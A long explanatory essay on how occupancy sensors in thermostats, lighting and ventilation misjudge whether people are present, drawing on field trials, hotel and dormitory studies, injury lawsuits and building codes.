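A troubleshooting page from Google, which bought Nest in 2014, suggests that the approach remained in use. It tells owners who move a thermostat to reset what it has learned, after which the thermostat will be ready to switch automatically again "in a few days". The length of the wait now depends on where the thermostat is and what it has learned about the household.

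The test may also explain what happened to the optometrist in Texas. Fisher and Matsuoka warned that people give a new thermostat extra attention in the first weeks, which can make its position look better than it is, so they proposed repeating the trial. A badly placed thermostat that passed at first and failed later would behave as his did, but Yang and Newman had no way to check whether this was the cause.

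Some poorly placed thermostats still seem to meet the threshold of ten detections a day. Bartzie (2022), a user of Google's support forum, reported that a Nest in a back hallway with very little foot traffic kept changing to Away after 60 minutes. This is a single unverified complaint, but even a little-used hallway could easily produce ten detections a day.

### Counting phones instead of people

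In March 2016, Engadget's *Nest devices get better at knowing when you're home* (2016) described the problem as one that owners had probably experienced. Nest responded with Home/Away Assist, which used the location of residents' phones as well as motion sensors. Fortune (2016) reported that Nest also introduced accounts for up to ten people per home. Before that, anyone who wanted to control the thermostat from their own phone had to share the password of the person who had installed it.

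Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* explains the current version. The app draws a large zone around the home, called a geofence, and the phone notifies the app when it enters or leaves. This helps with people a motion sensor can miss because they are still, such as someone reading in an armchair or sleeping upstairs, since their phone remains inside the zone.

The protection covers only people whose phones are registered. Smart Away, a feature from the American heating and cooling manufacturer Lennox, sets the temperature back once every participating phone or tablet has left the area. According to a Lennox help page last modified in March 2026, someone who is still at home without the app "can simply turn off Smart Away from the thermostat".

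That person first has to know that Smart Away exists, realize that it is why the house is getting cold, and find the setting. Turning the feature off also creates the situation the man in Arizona ended up in, because it may stay off after everyone has left unless somebody remembers to turn it back on.

Google's system is more forgiving because it also uses activity inside the home. Google's *How smart home devices help presence sensing* lists signals including motion, readings from a radar sensor in newer thermostats, a door bolt opening or closing, and someone playing music or adjusting the television. Adjusting the thermostat by hand also counts, so a guest who turns up the heat helps the system detect that someone is in. But a person reading in another room may produce none of these signals.

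The app's settings include a history of why the home switched between Home and Away over the past ten days, which is close to the explanations Yang and Newman wanted, but only the owner and people with full access can open it. The choice between Home and Away is also only in the app, so someone without the app can't switch the home back to Home directly. They can only adjust the thermostat by hand, or do something else the sensors register, and wait for the system to correct itself.

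Several kinds of people are likely to have no registered phone. Young children and some older people don't carry one. Babysitters, overnight guests, cleaners and carers may have phones but are seldom in the house long enough for anyone to add them. Some residents would rather not share their location. Others may drop out by accident, because Google lets each person use only one phone for this purpose, and enabling a second disables the first.

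Google tells owners to invite people they trust to control the home's Nest products, so counting someone's phone means giving that person access to the controls. An owner might reasonably refuse this access to a lodger or a cleaner, whose phone then isn't counted. Rented homes have a similar problem. When Michael11 asked on Google's forum about using the thermostats in rental units, another user replied that the tenants would have to join each thermostat's household and share their locations.

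Wrongly inferring that a home is empty can now affect more than its temperature. Google's *Say hello to Eco Temperatures* explained that some owners had been setting Away by hand while they were at home to save energy, and that this could turn off their lights and turn on their security camera. Nest therefore added a separate energy-saving setting that affects only the thermostat. Automatic switching, however, still puts the whole home into Away. If parents go out and the sensors miss the babysitter reading downstairs, she could lose the heating and lights while the camera starts to record her.

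## Sleeping people counted as absent in a Texas house, hotels and dormitories

A motion sensor will sooner or later detect someone reading in an armchair, because she will get up, but someone asleep may move very little for hours. A sleeper is also unlikely to correct the controller, because she won't notice the mistake until she wakes up too hot or too cold.

*Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential* describes a trial in which researchers at Texas A&M University and their partners measured how often sensors miss people in a single-family house in Texas. They installed a commercial smart thermostat, several presence sensors and a separate device that recorded when people were actually there. For 20 months they alternated weekly between normal and occupancy-based control, which let them compare the two across the same seasons, though in only one house.

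In the 2023 cooling season, occupancy-based control saved 1,958 kilowatt-hours, or 17.6 percent, and under some conditions it saved 35 percent in a day. The sensors were right 83.8 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 12.8 percent and a false negative rate of 47.4 percent. Around midnight the false negative rate was nearly 100 percent, because the sensors could not detect sleeping people. The researchers concluded that this significantly harmed the residents' comfort.

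Some of the savings probably came from the same error, since the air conditioner runs less on a hot night if the thermostat treats sleeping residents as absent.

Occupancy-based control also made the house less comfortable and led to long periods of high electricity demand on summer afternoons, probably because the house warmed up while it seemed empty and the air conditioner then had to run for a long time in the hottest part of the day. The researchers warned that this could strain the local grid if it happened in many homes. Their earlier simulation of homes in 40 American cities, summarized in Texas A&M University's *ARPA-E Publications*, also found that setbacks could greatly increase peak load. A "smart recovery" feature reduced the time that homes spent away from the setpoint by about 30 minutes. Such features usually start the equipment before people are due back, which doesn't help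 a sleeper because the controller doesn't predict that anyone will wake up in a house it has classified as empty.

### What the Texas error rates measure

*A Systematic Approach for Exploring Tradeoffs in Predictive HVAC Control Systems* (2017), a simulation based on 235 offices, calculates the two error rates in the usual way, as shares of occupied and of empty time. If the three Texas figures follow the same formulas and cover the same samples, they also determine how often the space was occupied. Call that share p. The sensors were wrong in 16.2 percent of samples, so

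0.474 × p + 0.128 × (1 − p) = 0.162

This gives p = 0.034 ÷ 0.346, or about 10 percent. At that rate, someone would be in the house for only 2.4 hours a day, which is hard to believe of a home where people slept.

The researchers may have counted each room separately. If one person is at home 60 percent of the time and the sensors cover six rooms, the average room is occupied 10 percent of the time. Or they may have divided the errors by the number of "empty" and "occupied" readings instead of by the true state. Then the house would have been occupied 83 percent of the time, and the sensors would have missed people for only about 6 percent of that time. But the sensors would also have read the house as empty only 10 percent of the time, which seems too little to save 17.6 percent of the energy. Counting by room fits better, unless the three figures come from different samples.

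If the count was by room, the 47.4 percent doesn't measure how often the thermostat treated the whole house as empty. During the day, a sensor can miss a man on the sofa without affecting the cooling if another sensor detects his wife in the kitchen. At midnight everyone is in bed, so all the sensors are likely to miss people at the same time.

### Scattered misses and long ones

The timing of the misses matters as much as their number. Suppose a sensor checks a room every five minutes and misses the occupant half the time, at random. With a 30-minute timeout, the controller starts a setback only after six misses in a row, which has a 1 in 64 chance in any half hour. A two-hour timeout requires 24 misses in a row, a chance of about 1 in 17 million. Now suppose a second sensor detects the same person throughout eight waking hours at home but misses her throughout eight hours of sleep. Its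 false negative rate is also 50 percent, but it causes a setback every night with either timeout.

Simulations based on field data support this. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Occupancy Sensor Errors on Energy Savings and Thermal Comfort*, Pinheiro, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that frequent false vacancies could leave a home more than 3 °C from its setpoint for long periods, though false vacancies did not make the home uncomfortable immediately.

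In a larger study, *Quantifying the impact of occupancy sensor errors on energy savings*, Pinheiro, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than ten thousand simulations across seven climate zones, using occupancy and sensor models fitted to the Texas house. They found that high accuracy did not guarantee the best result, and that a sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best balance of energy and comfort. If sensitivity has its usual meaning, the share of occupied time in which the sensor detects someone, a sensor in that range would miss people for 30 to 60 percent of the time they are present. The Texas sensors, at about 0.53, would already fall in that range. The best balance depends on how much weight comfort gets, and a family with a newborn might reasonably give it far more weight than the simulation did.

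Researchers who study thermostat data can fill some of these gaps afterwards. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) used records from ecobee thermostats. According to a figure it cites, their motion sensors detect people in only 33 percent of occupied time and have a false positive rate of 3 percent. The researchers filled gaps of up to two hours between detections by assuming the person had been at home throughout. A thermostat can't do this in real time because the detection that ends the gap hasn't happened yet.

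The same Texas group had earlier tested a prototype sensor in an apartment in College Station from late January to early July 2022, again alternating weekly. Pang, Smith-Cortez and colleagues (2023), in *Field testing of the energy-saving potential of an occupancy presence sensing system*, reported savings of 15.8 percent from March to July, but none in January and February, when someone was usually at home. The apartment spent slightly more night hours away from its setpoint, possibly because of false vacancies. In a later analysis, Pang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of HVAC energy savings through occupancy presence sensors*, put the cooling savings at 15.1 percent, or about 109 kilowatt-hours, worth about $14 at an assumed price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. The residents' comfort ratings fell from neutral to slightly dissatisfied.

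### Sensors for people who lie still

ARPA-E, which funded the Texas house trial, had acknowledged when it launched its sensor programme that the accuracy it wanted was "far beyond the limits" of the systems then available. It also supported work on how to test new systems. Chu (2022), in *Performance Evaluation of HVAC-Connected Occupancy Sensor Systems*, tested a new home detection system in a laboratory using typical household routines, and its average accuracy ranged from 62.4 to 76.4 percent.

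That is lower than the 83.8 percent in the Texas house, but the two figures don't show which sensor is better, because accuracy also depends on how often the space is occupied. A second set of tests changed one condition at a time to find out what made the system fail. The light level, where people were in the home, an extra door near the entrance and a television that was on all affected performance, but the number of people and the presence of large objects did not. A sensor that performs well in a bright living room may therefore do worse in a dark bedroom, where detecting a motionless person matters most.

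Some hotels combine motion sensors with other ways of detecting guests. The Hyatt at Olive 8 in Seattle also used sound detection and a key-card switch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Do hotel thermostats with motion sensors have you waking up*. Sound detection can pick up someone talking or snoring in bed, but not someone sleeping quietly.

### Door switches, and two guests in one room

The newspaper was answering a reader from California. In the warmer months, she and her husband often woke up sweating in hotel rooms, with the thermostat reading several degrees above the temperature they had set. The columnist suggested buying a Mylar balloon with trailing ribbons and letting it drift around the room to trigger the motion sensor, but did not mention anyone who had tried it. If the trick worked, it would also keep the air conditioning on after the couple went out, unless they put the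 balloon away.

A better remedy adds a door switch. Jeff Raber of Schneider Electric, which makes such systems, explained the logic to the Los Angeles Times. It works roughly as follows:

1. A guest opens the door, comes in and closes it.
2. The motion sensor detects someone after the door has closed, so the system marks the room as occupied.
3. The system keeps the guest's chosen temperature until the door next opens, even if the sensor detects nothing all night.
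4. When the door opens again, the system checks for motion. If it detects none for 10 to 15 minutes, it starts the setback.

This works because a guest normally can't leave without opening the door. The sensor only has to detect her once, as she walks in, so it doesn't matter if she then lies still. Mozer's house similarly kept a room marked as occupied until someone appeared in the next one.

The logic can fail when two people share the room. One might go for a run at six in the morning while the other stays asleep. The door opens and closes, and the system checks for motion. If the sleeper doesn't move enough for the sensor to detect her by 6:15, the system marks the room as empty and lets the temperature drift.

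How often a sleeper is counted as absent depends on how much she moves and how long the system waits for movement. Suppose she makes a detectable movement once every 20 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that she makes none in 15 minutes is e^(−15/20), or 47 percent. With a 45-minute wait, it falls to about 11 percent. Once the setback begins, it lasts an average of 20 minutes, until her next movement, and the system then treats the room as occupied until the door opens again. If the sensor doesn't cover the bed, the setback may last until she gets up.

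Bookings usually show how many people are staying in a room, so a hotel could reduce this risk as Mozer's house did, by waiting longer when there is more than one occupant. The longer wait would waste some energy whenever all the guests went out together.

Leaving a second card in a key-card switch would keep the cooling on for a sleeping guest. It would also let guests cool an empty room all day, which the hotel installed the switch to prevent.

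### What the hotel trials measured

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran the largest of these hotel trials for the US Department of Energy between December 2011 and August 2012. *Guest Room HVAC Occupancy-Based Control Technology Demonstration* (Sullivan and Blanchard, 2012) evaluated systems from five vendors in six Marriott hotels in the Washington, Dallas and Los Angeles areas. In each hotel, the researchers matched eight rooms into four pairs, with occupancy-based control in one room of each pair and an ordinary thermostat in the other. Savings averaged 18.4 percent, ranging from 10.8 to 26.5 percent between hotels. The equipment would take between 5 and 18 years to pay for itself.

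The researchers listed three measurements: the electric current each unit drew, the temperature of the air it supplied, and whether the room was rented. None of these shows whether the guest was comfortable. They also asked the vendors for records of when each room was occupied, but the data arrived in inconsistent forms, so they relied on the hotels' rental records. The trial therefore provides no false negative rate.

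Sullivan and Blanchard found no complaints from guests or staff. They acknowledged that they had not formally surveyed anyone and that complaints could have gone unnoticed because only about 3 percent of each hotel's rooms took part. A guest who sleeps badly in a warm room may also blame the hotel or the weather and leave without mentioning the thermostat.

The trial also excluded the systems most likely to fail. Every vendor had to combine a motion or ultrasonic sensor with a door switch, because Marriott and others had already had trouble with products that had no door switch. Hotel operators were especially critical of systems that turned off the heating or cooling at night. The requirement is good evidence that the industry knew about the problem, but it also makes the absence of complaints weak evidence about thermostats that rely on motion alone. Even with door switches, the researchers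 recommended mounting sensors in view of the beds and putting one in every room of a suite. They found that some sensors were broken or poorly placed and some door switches were missing.

*Characterizing Variations in the Indoor Temperature and Humidity of Guest Rooms* (2020) followed 20 rooms in a Washington hotel for a year from June 2015. When a guest took the card out of its slot, the setpoint changed to 15.6 °C in winter or 26.7 °C in summer. Guests completed 205 surveys, and most were satisfied. In the heating season, 14 percent were dissatisfied with the temperature, and 18 percent said it interfered with their work. More than half of the causes of discomfort guests gave that season involved the thermostat, including slow heating and rooms that were too cold when they came in.

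These guests could leave the card in its slot overnight, so the card system did not count them as absent while they slept. Much of the discomfort came from setbacks that began correctly, when rooms were empty, but had not ended by the time the guests returned. One room where guests complained of the cold had fallen to between 18 and 19 °C, well above the winter setback temperature, but took an hour and a half to return to 22.2 °C. The room next door lost heat much more slowly under the same system. In the rooms most exposed to the weather, guests tended to choose higher temperatures when it was cold outside, perhaps because they thought this would warm the room faster. These higher settings would cancel some of the savings.

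The researchers had installed their own motion sensors to record when guests were in their rooms. They distrusted the sensors at night, so they excluded periods between 7 p.m. and 9 a.m. when a sensor detected nobody in a rented room. Guests reported being asleep for a median of 70 percent of their time in the room, so a controller using the same sensors would have been least reliable for most of that time. More than 90 percent of the guests were business travellers staying alone, so the survey provides little evidence about couples who share a card.

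A smaller trial suggests that motion sensors can be acceptable if the controller limits how far the temperature drifts when it wrongly infers that a room is empty. *Central Hotel Guest Room Energy Controls* (Pistochini, Harrington and colleagues, 2010) tested thermostats with built-in motion sensors in eight rooms of a San Diego hotel and compared them with four other rooms. The timeout was 10 minutes during the day and 45 minutes at night. The thermostat estimated how quickly the equipment could restore each room's temperature and allowed only as much drift as the equipment could reverse in 12 minutes, up to 8°F (4.4°C). After a full day without a detection, it allowed slightly more.

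Neither guests nor staff complained, and the researchers estimated that the full system, which also used information from the front desk, would save 25 percent of cooling energy. The coastal weather was mild, so a sleeper whom the sensor missed would probably not have become very hot. The mild weather also left little cooling energy to save, and a system saving about 100 kilowatt-hours per room a year would take 27 years to pay for itself.

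The cold room in Washington gained about 3.7 °C in 90 minutes, so at the same rate it could recover only about half a degree in 12 minutes. Under its 12-minute rule, the San Diego thermostat would have let the room cool by only about that much, which would have prevented most of the discomfort but also most of the savings from that room. The rule protects sleeping guests without detecting them, because it limits how far the temperature can drift while the controller wrongly treats the room as empty.

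### Why the Davis dormitories saved so little in term time

The University of California, Davis, installed similar thermostats in about 2,500 student bedrooms. Pritoni, Woolley and Modera (2016), in *Do occupancy-responsive learning thermostats save energy?*, studied three of the residence halls, each with 110 bedrooms. They switched the occupancy features on and off in alternate weeks for 13 months in two of the halls. They measured each building's total energy use for heating or cooling, rather than adding up how long the equipment in each room ran.

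| Period | Measured savings |
|---|---|
| Cooling during term | 0.1 to 9.8 percent |
| Heating during term | 5.8 to 7.9 percent |
| Cooling outside term | 20.7 to 29.0 percent |

A consultant's simulation had predicted 10 to 25 percent for cooling and 20 to 50 percent for heating. The term-time results surprised the researchers, because the cooling units in vacant rooms had almost stopped running and on average only 60 to 70 percent of the bedrooms were occupied.

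The main explanation is that heat moves between rooms. In *Why occupancy-responsive adaptive thermostats do not always save*, Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues compare the pattern of empty rooms during term to a checkerboard. A student leaves for class while the neighbours stay in and keep their rooms cool. Heat from outside enters the empty room and passes through the walls into the neighbours' rooms, whose cooling units have to remove it.

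An invented example shows how large this effect can be. It is 35 °C outside, the neighbouring rooms are at 23 °C, and heat passes three times as easily through the inside walls as through the outside wall. With its cooling off, the empty room settles at 26 °C, where the 9-degree difference across the outside wall brings in as much heat as the 3-degree difference across the inside walls carries away. If the room were kept at 23 °C, the difference across the outside wall would be 12 degrees. Switching off the room's cooling unit completely therefore cuts the heat the building has to remove for that room by only 25 percent, from 12 units to 9.

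Setbacks during short absences also save very little energy. Woolley and colleagues simulated a single room and found that the energy saved while it drifted towards the setback temperature was almost the same as the extra energy it needed to recover. Most of the net saving came while the equipment held the room at the setback temperature, and many students came back before their rooms reached it. A setback that lasted only as long as someone's nap would likewise save almost nothing, and it could leave her uncomfortable for an hour.

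Outside term, the halls housed conference guests, and no more than 21 percent of the rooms were occupied at any time. Whole groups of neighbouring rooms could warm up together and stay warm, so the savings were much larger.

These findings also cast some doubt on the Marriott figures, which came from equipment run time in paired rooms. Pritoni and colleagues warned against comparing a controlled room with an ordinary room next to it, because the ordinary room may use extra energy to cool its neighbour, which exaggerates the difference between them. At one of the Dallas hotels, the pairs included rooms 329 and 331, which were probably adjacent. The true savings may therefore have been lower than 18.4 percent. Woolley and colleagues still considered hotels suitable for the technology, especially if empty rooms are grouped together.

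The Davis thermostats had a light sensor and logic intended to distinguish a sleeping student from an empty room. Darkness alone isn't enough, because students turn off the lights both when they go to bed and when they go out. With two students in each bedroom, one could leave for an early class while the other slept. The trial can't show how often the thermostats got this wrong, because the occupancy records came from the thermostats themselves.

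During term, such a mistake would probably have done little harm. The surrounding rooms kept vacant rooms close to their normal temperature, so a student whom the thermostat missed would hardly have noticed. A conference guest in August, surrounded by empty rooms that had been warming for days, would have been much less protected. Anyone the system missed would have been hottest when the building was nearly empty, which is also when the system saved the most energy.

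## Lights that went out on people

A lighting failure is a passing annoyance, as ARPA-E assumed, only if the occupant can turn the light back on. In 2010 an English court ruled on the case of a woman who could not turn the light back on.

### The Harrogate case

A bulletin from the law firm Thompsons briefly describes a case without naming the parties or the judge. The claimant was a guest at a grand hall in Harrogate, England. The motion sensor for the lights in the ladies' toilets was in the room outside, and it switched them off after 20 minutes without movement. The lights went out as she stood up in her cubicle to pull up her trousers. She became disoriented, lost her footing while trying to fasten her trousers and open the door, and fractured her ankle.

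The lamp goes out on the woman in the armchair because she keeps still. The Harrogate guest was moving, but the sensor could not detect anything inside the toilet, so a more sensitive one in the same place would probably have missed the guest too. Another guest walking through the outer room would have restarted the timer, so the lights were most likely to go out on someone who was there alone, with nobody nearby to help.

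The defendant argued that the Occupiers' Liability Act required it to take reasonable steps to keep visitors reasonably safe, and that it had done so. It also argued that there had been no earlier accidents and that motion sensors were ecologically sound.

On 24 March 2010 the judge at Newcastle upon Tyne County Court found for the guest. He held that it was reasonably foreseeable that a guest would need more than 20 minutes and that sudden darkness could injure her. He called the sensor's location misguided and the lack of a warning unreasonable, and he did not find her partly to blame. The ruling does not bind other courts.

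The clean accident record was weak evidence of safety. Suppose the lights go out on ten guests a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of being hurt in a fall. The chance of no injuries in five years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so most halls with this hazard would have a clean record.

The hall could have saved nearly as much electricity with a sensor that covered the cubicles. Weightmans, another British law firm, recommends movement sensors to businesses that want to cut their bills, but warns that concern about energy use is no defence if the lighting is inadequate.

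Because the sensor was in the wrong room, the controller wrongly inferred that no one was there, and the guest could not use the usual override of moving to turn the light back on. A pull cord in the cubicle would have let her restore the light. Without one, she had to leave the cubicle in the dark to do so, and she fell while trying.

The lack of a warning was a separate fault. After the accident, a sign went up telling guests about the 20-minute limit. The claimant, who had a delicate stomach, testified that if she had seen such a sign, she would have been quicker or used the toilet in her own room. The sign might therefore have prevented her injury, but only because she would have planned her visit around the timer. It would do little for a guest who fell ill in the cubicle or could not read English.

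### A similar fall in Ohio

A shopper lost a similar claim in *Medina v. Target Corporation* (2021), in the federal court for the Northern District of Ohio. She was alone in a store's family restroom, sitting on the toilet, when the lights went out. The store's director said that a motion sensor turned them off after ten minutes without movement and back on when it detected any. The shopper screamed for her son, stood up without fastening her trousers, took two or three steps towards the sink and fell.

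The court ruled for Target without a trial because Medina could not say what had made her slip, and because Ohio law treats darkness as an "open and obvious" danger that a store does not have to protect customers from. Another Ohio court had let a claim proceed when the lights went out on someone partway down a flight of stairs. Medina, however, had been safely seated, and the court held that a reasonable person would have waved her arms to turn the lights back on and pulled up her trousers before walking.

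This assumes that waving would have worked. She said she walked a few steps and then lay on the floor crying out for 25 to 30 minutes, and that the lights stayed off throughout. Her son testified that they came on when he stepped into the room. If both accounts are right, the sensor missed a person walking and might have missed a wave too. But she offered no maintenance records or other evidence of a fault, and she thought the lights had gone out after "maybe two" minutes, which doesn't fit a ten-minute timer.

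The Harrogate guest had a stronger case on the facts, because she was already on her feet and waving would not have helped her.

The Ohio court assumed that a reasonable person can wave her arms. Some people can't, such as a man weakened by a stroke or a woman who needs both hands on the grab rails to stay upright. The court did not have to consider them because it noted that Medina walked without a cane and had no trouble getting around. No reported case seems to involve a claimant who could not move enough to trigger a sensor. The two lawsuits show that people fall when automatic lights go out, but no one appears to have counted the injuries.

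### What energy codes require

The 20-minute delay in Harrogate is also the longest that the International Energy Conservation Code (IECC) allows. Most US states base their rules for commercial buildings on this model code. According to DiLouie's *2024 IECC and Lighting Controls*, occupancy sensors must turn the lights off within 20 minutes of people leaving, and a building can earn efficiency credits by cutting the delay to 10.

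A sensor can't tell when people left, so in practice the limit applies to the time since the last detection, as Britt (2020) describes in *IECC Q&A*. The Harrogate setting would therefore have complied, and so would a much shorter one, because the rule sets a maximum but no minimum. An American hotel that gave guests 40 minutes would normally break the code.

The code does allow an exception to automatic shutoff. *CECD1-26-22*, Jouaneh's proposal for the 2024 edition, applies it to spaces where shutoff "could endanger occupant safety or security". The same text lists restrooms among the spaces that must have sensors, which would weaken a hotel's argument that the exception covers a windowless toilet.

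The code also requires a manual control, though mainly so that people can turn the lights off. In most rooms the sensor may raise the lights only to half power, so occupants also need a switch to get full light. In restrooms and some other places, the sensor may turn the lights fully on. Britt, explaining the 2018 edition for the code's publisher, wrote that even these places needed an accessible switch. Jouaneh's text would let restrooms do without one. DiLouie describes a similar exemption in the published 2024 edition, giving corridors and indoor parking as examples. If a restroom has no switch, a person the sensor misses cannot override it, and even a switch by the main door is little use to someone in a locked cubicle.

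California's 2019 code went further by requiring that occupants be able to turn the lights on as well as off, according to Energy Code Ace's *5.4 Mandatory Lighting Controls*, a guide to the state's rules. The guide also describes an exception for single-occupant restrooms and bathing rooms in healthcare facilities, where the control may be outside, beside the door. These rooms are likely to have more users with limited movement than most. California's 2025 code gives these users some protection by exempting healthcare facilities from automatic shutoff (inside.lighting, 2025). An energy-saving timer should therefore not turn the light off on a patient there, but somebody in the corridor could still do so by mistake.

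Washington State Legislature rules allow small storage rooms, copy rooms and janitors' closets to use a timer switch, which turns the lights off within 15 minutes of someone turning them on. At least once in the last five minutes, the switch must make a sound and blink the lights. The same warning might have given the Harrogate guest time to dress and leave while she could still see. But the rules require it only for timer switches, and restrooms must have occupancy sensors, so no warning is required there.

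### Fifteen minutes in an elevator

California also requires elevators to switch off their lighting and ventilation when empty. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.14 Elevator Lighting and Ventilation Controls* describes the test. The tester confirms that both go off after 15 minutes with nobody inside and come back on as soon as someone enters. The tester then stands in the elevator with the door closed for 15 minutes to check that both stay on.

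This directly tests for false vacancy. A similar test in Harrogate, with someone sitting in a closed cubicle for just over 20 minutes, would have exposed the fault before any guest used the room.

The elevator test would still miss many sensors that fail to detect motionless people, because it doesn't require the tester to keep still. If the sensor detects her shifting her feet after five minutes, the lights won't go out until minute 20, after she has finished the test and left. She would have to stand motionless for the full 15 minutes, and preferably a little longer, to find the problem.

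A passenger stuck in an elevator might sit on the floor for an hour. If the sensor misses her, she loses the ventilation as well as the light. The darkness would alert her if she was conscious, and moving would probably restore the light and ventilation. Some elevators detect passengers by weight instead, which should work even if she has fainted.

### Escape routes

Corridors, stairs and other escape routes have stricter lighting rules because people may need to leave in a hurry. The International Building Code (IBC), another American model code, requires at least 1 footcandle (11 lux) on the floor whenever the space that the route serves is occupied. The 2024 text requires 10 footcandles (108 lux) on stairs "when the stairway is in use" (quoted in Chappell, Haupt and Siu, 2024, *Measurement of illumination on stairways*).

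An energy code that turns off lights in empty corridors can conflict with this, since a corridor may be empty while the offices along it are full. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Illuminating the means of egress* interprets the IBC as forbidding most dimming or switching off of escape lighting while a building is occupied. NFPA 101, the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code, allows sensors to turn it off temporarily if each control device meets these conditions:

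1. If it is new, a testing organization has listed it as meeting the relevant safety standard.
2. It turns the lights on automatically when normal power fails, and someone has evaluated it for this purpose.
3. Its timer runs for at least 15 minutes.
4. Any movement by an occupant in the area that the lights serve activates it.
5. If it is new and the building has a fire alarm, the alarm also activates it.
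6. It does not turn off lights that charge glow-in-the-dark exit signs or path markers.
7. It does not turn off exit signs or battery-equipped emergency lights.

*Egress And Emergency Lighting in a Controls World* (Mesh, 2023) gives the same list. A first draft of changes to the escape chapter for the next edition (NFPA, 2024) left the rule unchanged. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* page does not mention escape lighting among the main changes.

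Where a building has to meet both NFPA 101 and the IECC's usual limit, a sensor that turns escape lights off completely must wait between 15 and 20 minutes. NFPA 101 also requires movement anywhere in the area the lights serve to activate them. That requirement would have mattered more in Harrogate than the minimum wait, because movement in the toilet cubicle did not activate the lights that served it. The American rule covers escape routes and might not apply to a toilet cubicle even in the United States, but it shows that a code can rule out this fault in one sentence.

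Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Ten things to know about emergency illumination* quotes an older version of NFPA 101 that required controls with "fail-safe operation". The newer wording specifies what happens when the power fails, but not when the sensor breaks. In New York City, if a sensor or control fails, the lights must go to the level that the building code requires. This conservative default can waste electricity, as it did at a school whose failed control system left its lights on.

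A fail-safe would not have helped the Harrogate guest, because nothing had broken. New York's other condition protects people in her position if they are on an escape route, because the controls may not dim the lights there below the required minimum, even when the sensors detect nobody. Like the San Diego hotel's 12-minute rule, this limits the harm to people the sensor misses.

Leaving some light on costs little. Jouaneh proposed dimming stair lights to half power when nobody is there, and estimated that stairwells are empty 90 percent of the time. For a 30-watt light, this saves 15 watts for about 7,900 hours a year, or 118 kilowatt-hours, worth about $13. Switching the light off completely would save about twice as much, so keeping the stairs half lit costs about $13 a year per light. That is very little compared with a broken ankle, which is the kind of irreversible harm that some impact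 measures are meant to prevent.

Officials disagree about how much of a building one detection should light. Phoenix accepts sensors under the IBC if they cover the whole building and combine infrared with ultrasonic detection. According to *Motion Sensor Controlled Illumination* (Runge and Belyeu, 2011), detecting one person anywhere on a floor must light that floor's entire escape route, as well as the stairs and lobbies that all floors share. If the sensors miss a man at his desk, his colleagues' movements will keep his way out lit. But once he is the only one left, the lights depend on the sensors detecting him.

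Kansas is less strict. The Kansas Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Fire Fact 051* states that escape routes need light whenever the building is occupied, even if nobody is using them. But it accepts sensors that light only the areas where they detect motion, so someone may open an office door onto a dark corridor and depend on the sensor to detect her. For ordinary switches, the fire marshal's office calls for a key, a cover or no switch at all, so that nobody can darken the corridor. The energy code usually requires a manual off switch, but in Jouaneh's text, corridors and stairways are exempt.

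Emergency lighting would not have solved the Harrogate problem either. The IBC requires it in public restrooms larger than 300 square feet (28 m²), but only for power failures. When a sensor times out, the building still has power, so a standard battery-powered emergency light stays off.

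## Ventilation set by an estimate of how many people are present

Demand-controlled ventilation changes the supply of outdoor air according to an estimate of how many people are in a room. Most systems base this estimate on carbon dioxide, which people exhale. The idea was about twenty years old when Emmerich and Persily (2001) reviewed it for the US government's standards institute in *State-of-the-Art Review of CO2 Demand Controlled Ventilation Technology and Application*. Because these systems vary the supply, they can cause a shortage of outdoor air, which ARPA-E warned can go unnoticed, unlike a lighting failure.

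### From carbon dioxide to airflow

If the number of people and the airflow stay constant for long enough, the concentration of carbon dioxide settles at a level given by

indoor concentration − outdoor concentration = emission per person × number of people ÷ airflow

In offices, when the indoor carbon dioxide concentration settles at 700 parts per million (ppm) above the outdoor concentration, each person is getting about 7.5 litres of outdoor air per second, according to *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings* (Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010). This implies that each person exhales about 7.5 × 0.0007 = 0.00525 litres of carbon dioxide per second, or about a third of a litre per minute.

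Suppose a classroom holds 30 people, the outdoor air contains 400 ppm of CO2, and the controller adjusts the airflow to keep the room at 1,000 ppm. If everyone exhales as much CO2 as an office worker (a simplification, since children exhale less), together they add 0.1575 litres per second. To limit the rise to 600 ppm, the controller must supply 0.1575 ÷ 0.0006 = 263 litres of outdoor air per second.

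If the sensor reads 200 ppm too low, it reports 1,000 ppm when the room is at 1,200, and the controller supplies less air than it would with a correct reading.

| Sensor | True concentration | Airflow | Airflow per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,000 ppm | 263 L/s | 8.8 L/s |
| Reads 200 ppm too low | 1,200 ppm | 197 L/s | 6.6 L/s |
| Reads 200 ppm too high | 800 ppm | 394 L/s | 13.1 L/s |

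With the low sensor, the class gets a quarter less air than it needs, enough for only 22 or 23 people. This is a partial false vacancy, in which the controller undercounts the people in the room. With the high sensor, the building heats or cools 50% more air than necessary, which raises the energy bill.

### The delay after people arrive

Carbon dioxide takes time to build up. Suppose the same class comes back from lunch to a room of 200 cubic metres that contains fresh air, and the controller is supplying only 50 litres per second because the room has been empty. After t seconds, the concentration has risen by

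(total emission ÷ airflow) × (1 − e^(−airflow × t ÷ volume))

At this airflow the concentration would eventually rise by 3,150 ppm. The controller increases the airflow only when the concentration passes 1,000 ppm, after about 14 minutes. With the sensor that reads 200 ppm too low, the increase comes after nearly 20 minutes.

The delay does limited harm. Like carbon dioxide, body odours and other substances that people give off build up gradually, so a room full of fresh air doesn't need the full airflow as soon as the class sits down. In *Measurement and Control of Ventilation Rates in Commercial Buildings in California*, Chan, Dutton and Fisk (2019) count the automatic allowance for such lags as an advantage of carbon dioxide control over people counters. A sensor that reads low is a more serious problem, because the room gets too little fresh air throughout the class.

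### How accurate the sensors are

Fisk, Faulkner and Sullivan (2007) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked 44 sensors in nine California buildings for *A Pilot Study of the Accuracy of CO2 Sensors in Commercial Buildings*. Where they compared a sensor with a reference instrument beside it, the errors ranged from 378 ppm too low to 1,013 ppm too high. In one building, three sensors read 0 or 1 ppm when the air contained about 340 to 380 ppm.

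An ordinary room can't contain less carbon dioxide than the air outside, so a reading near zero means that something is broken. A controller that used the reading without checking it would treat the room as empty, while one with a conservative default would supply enough air for a full room.

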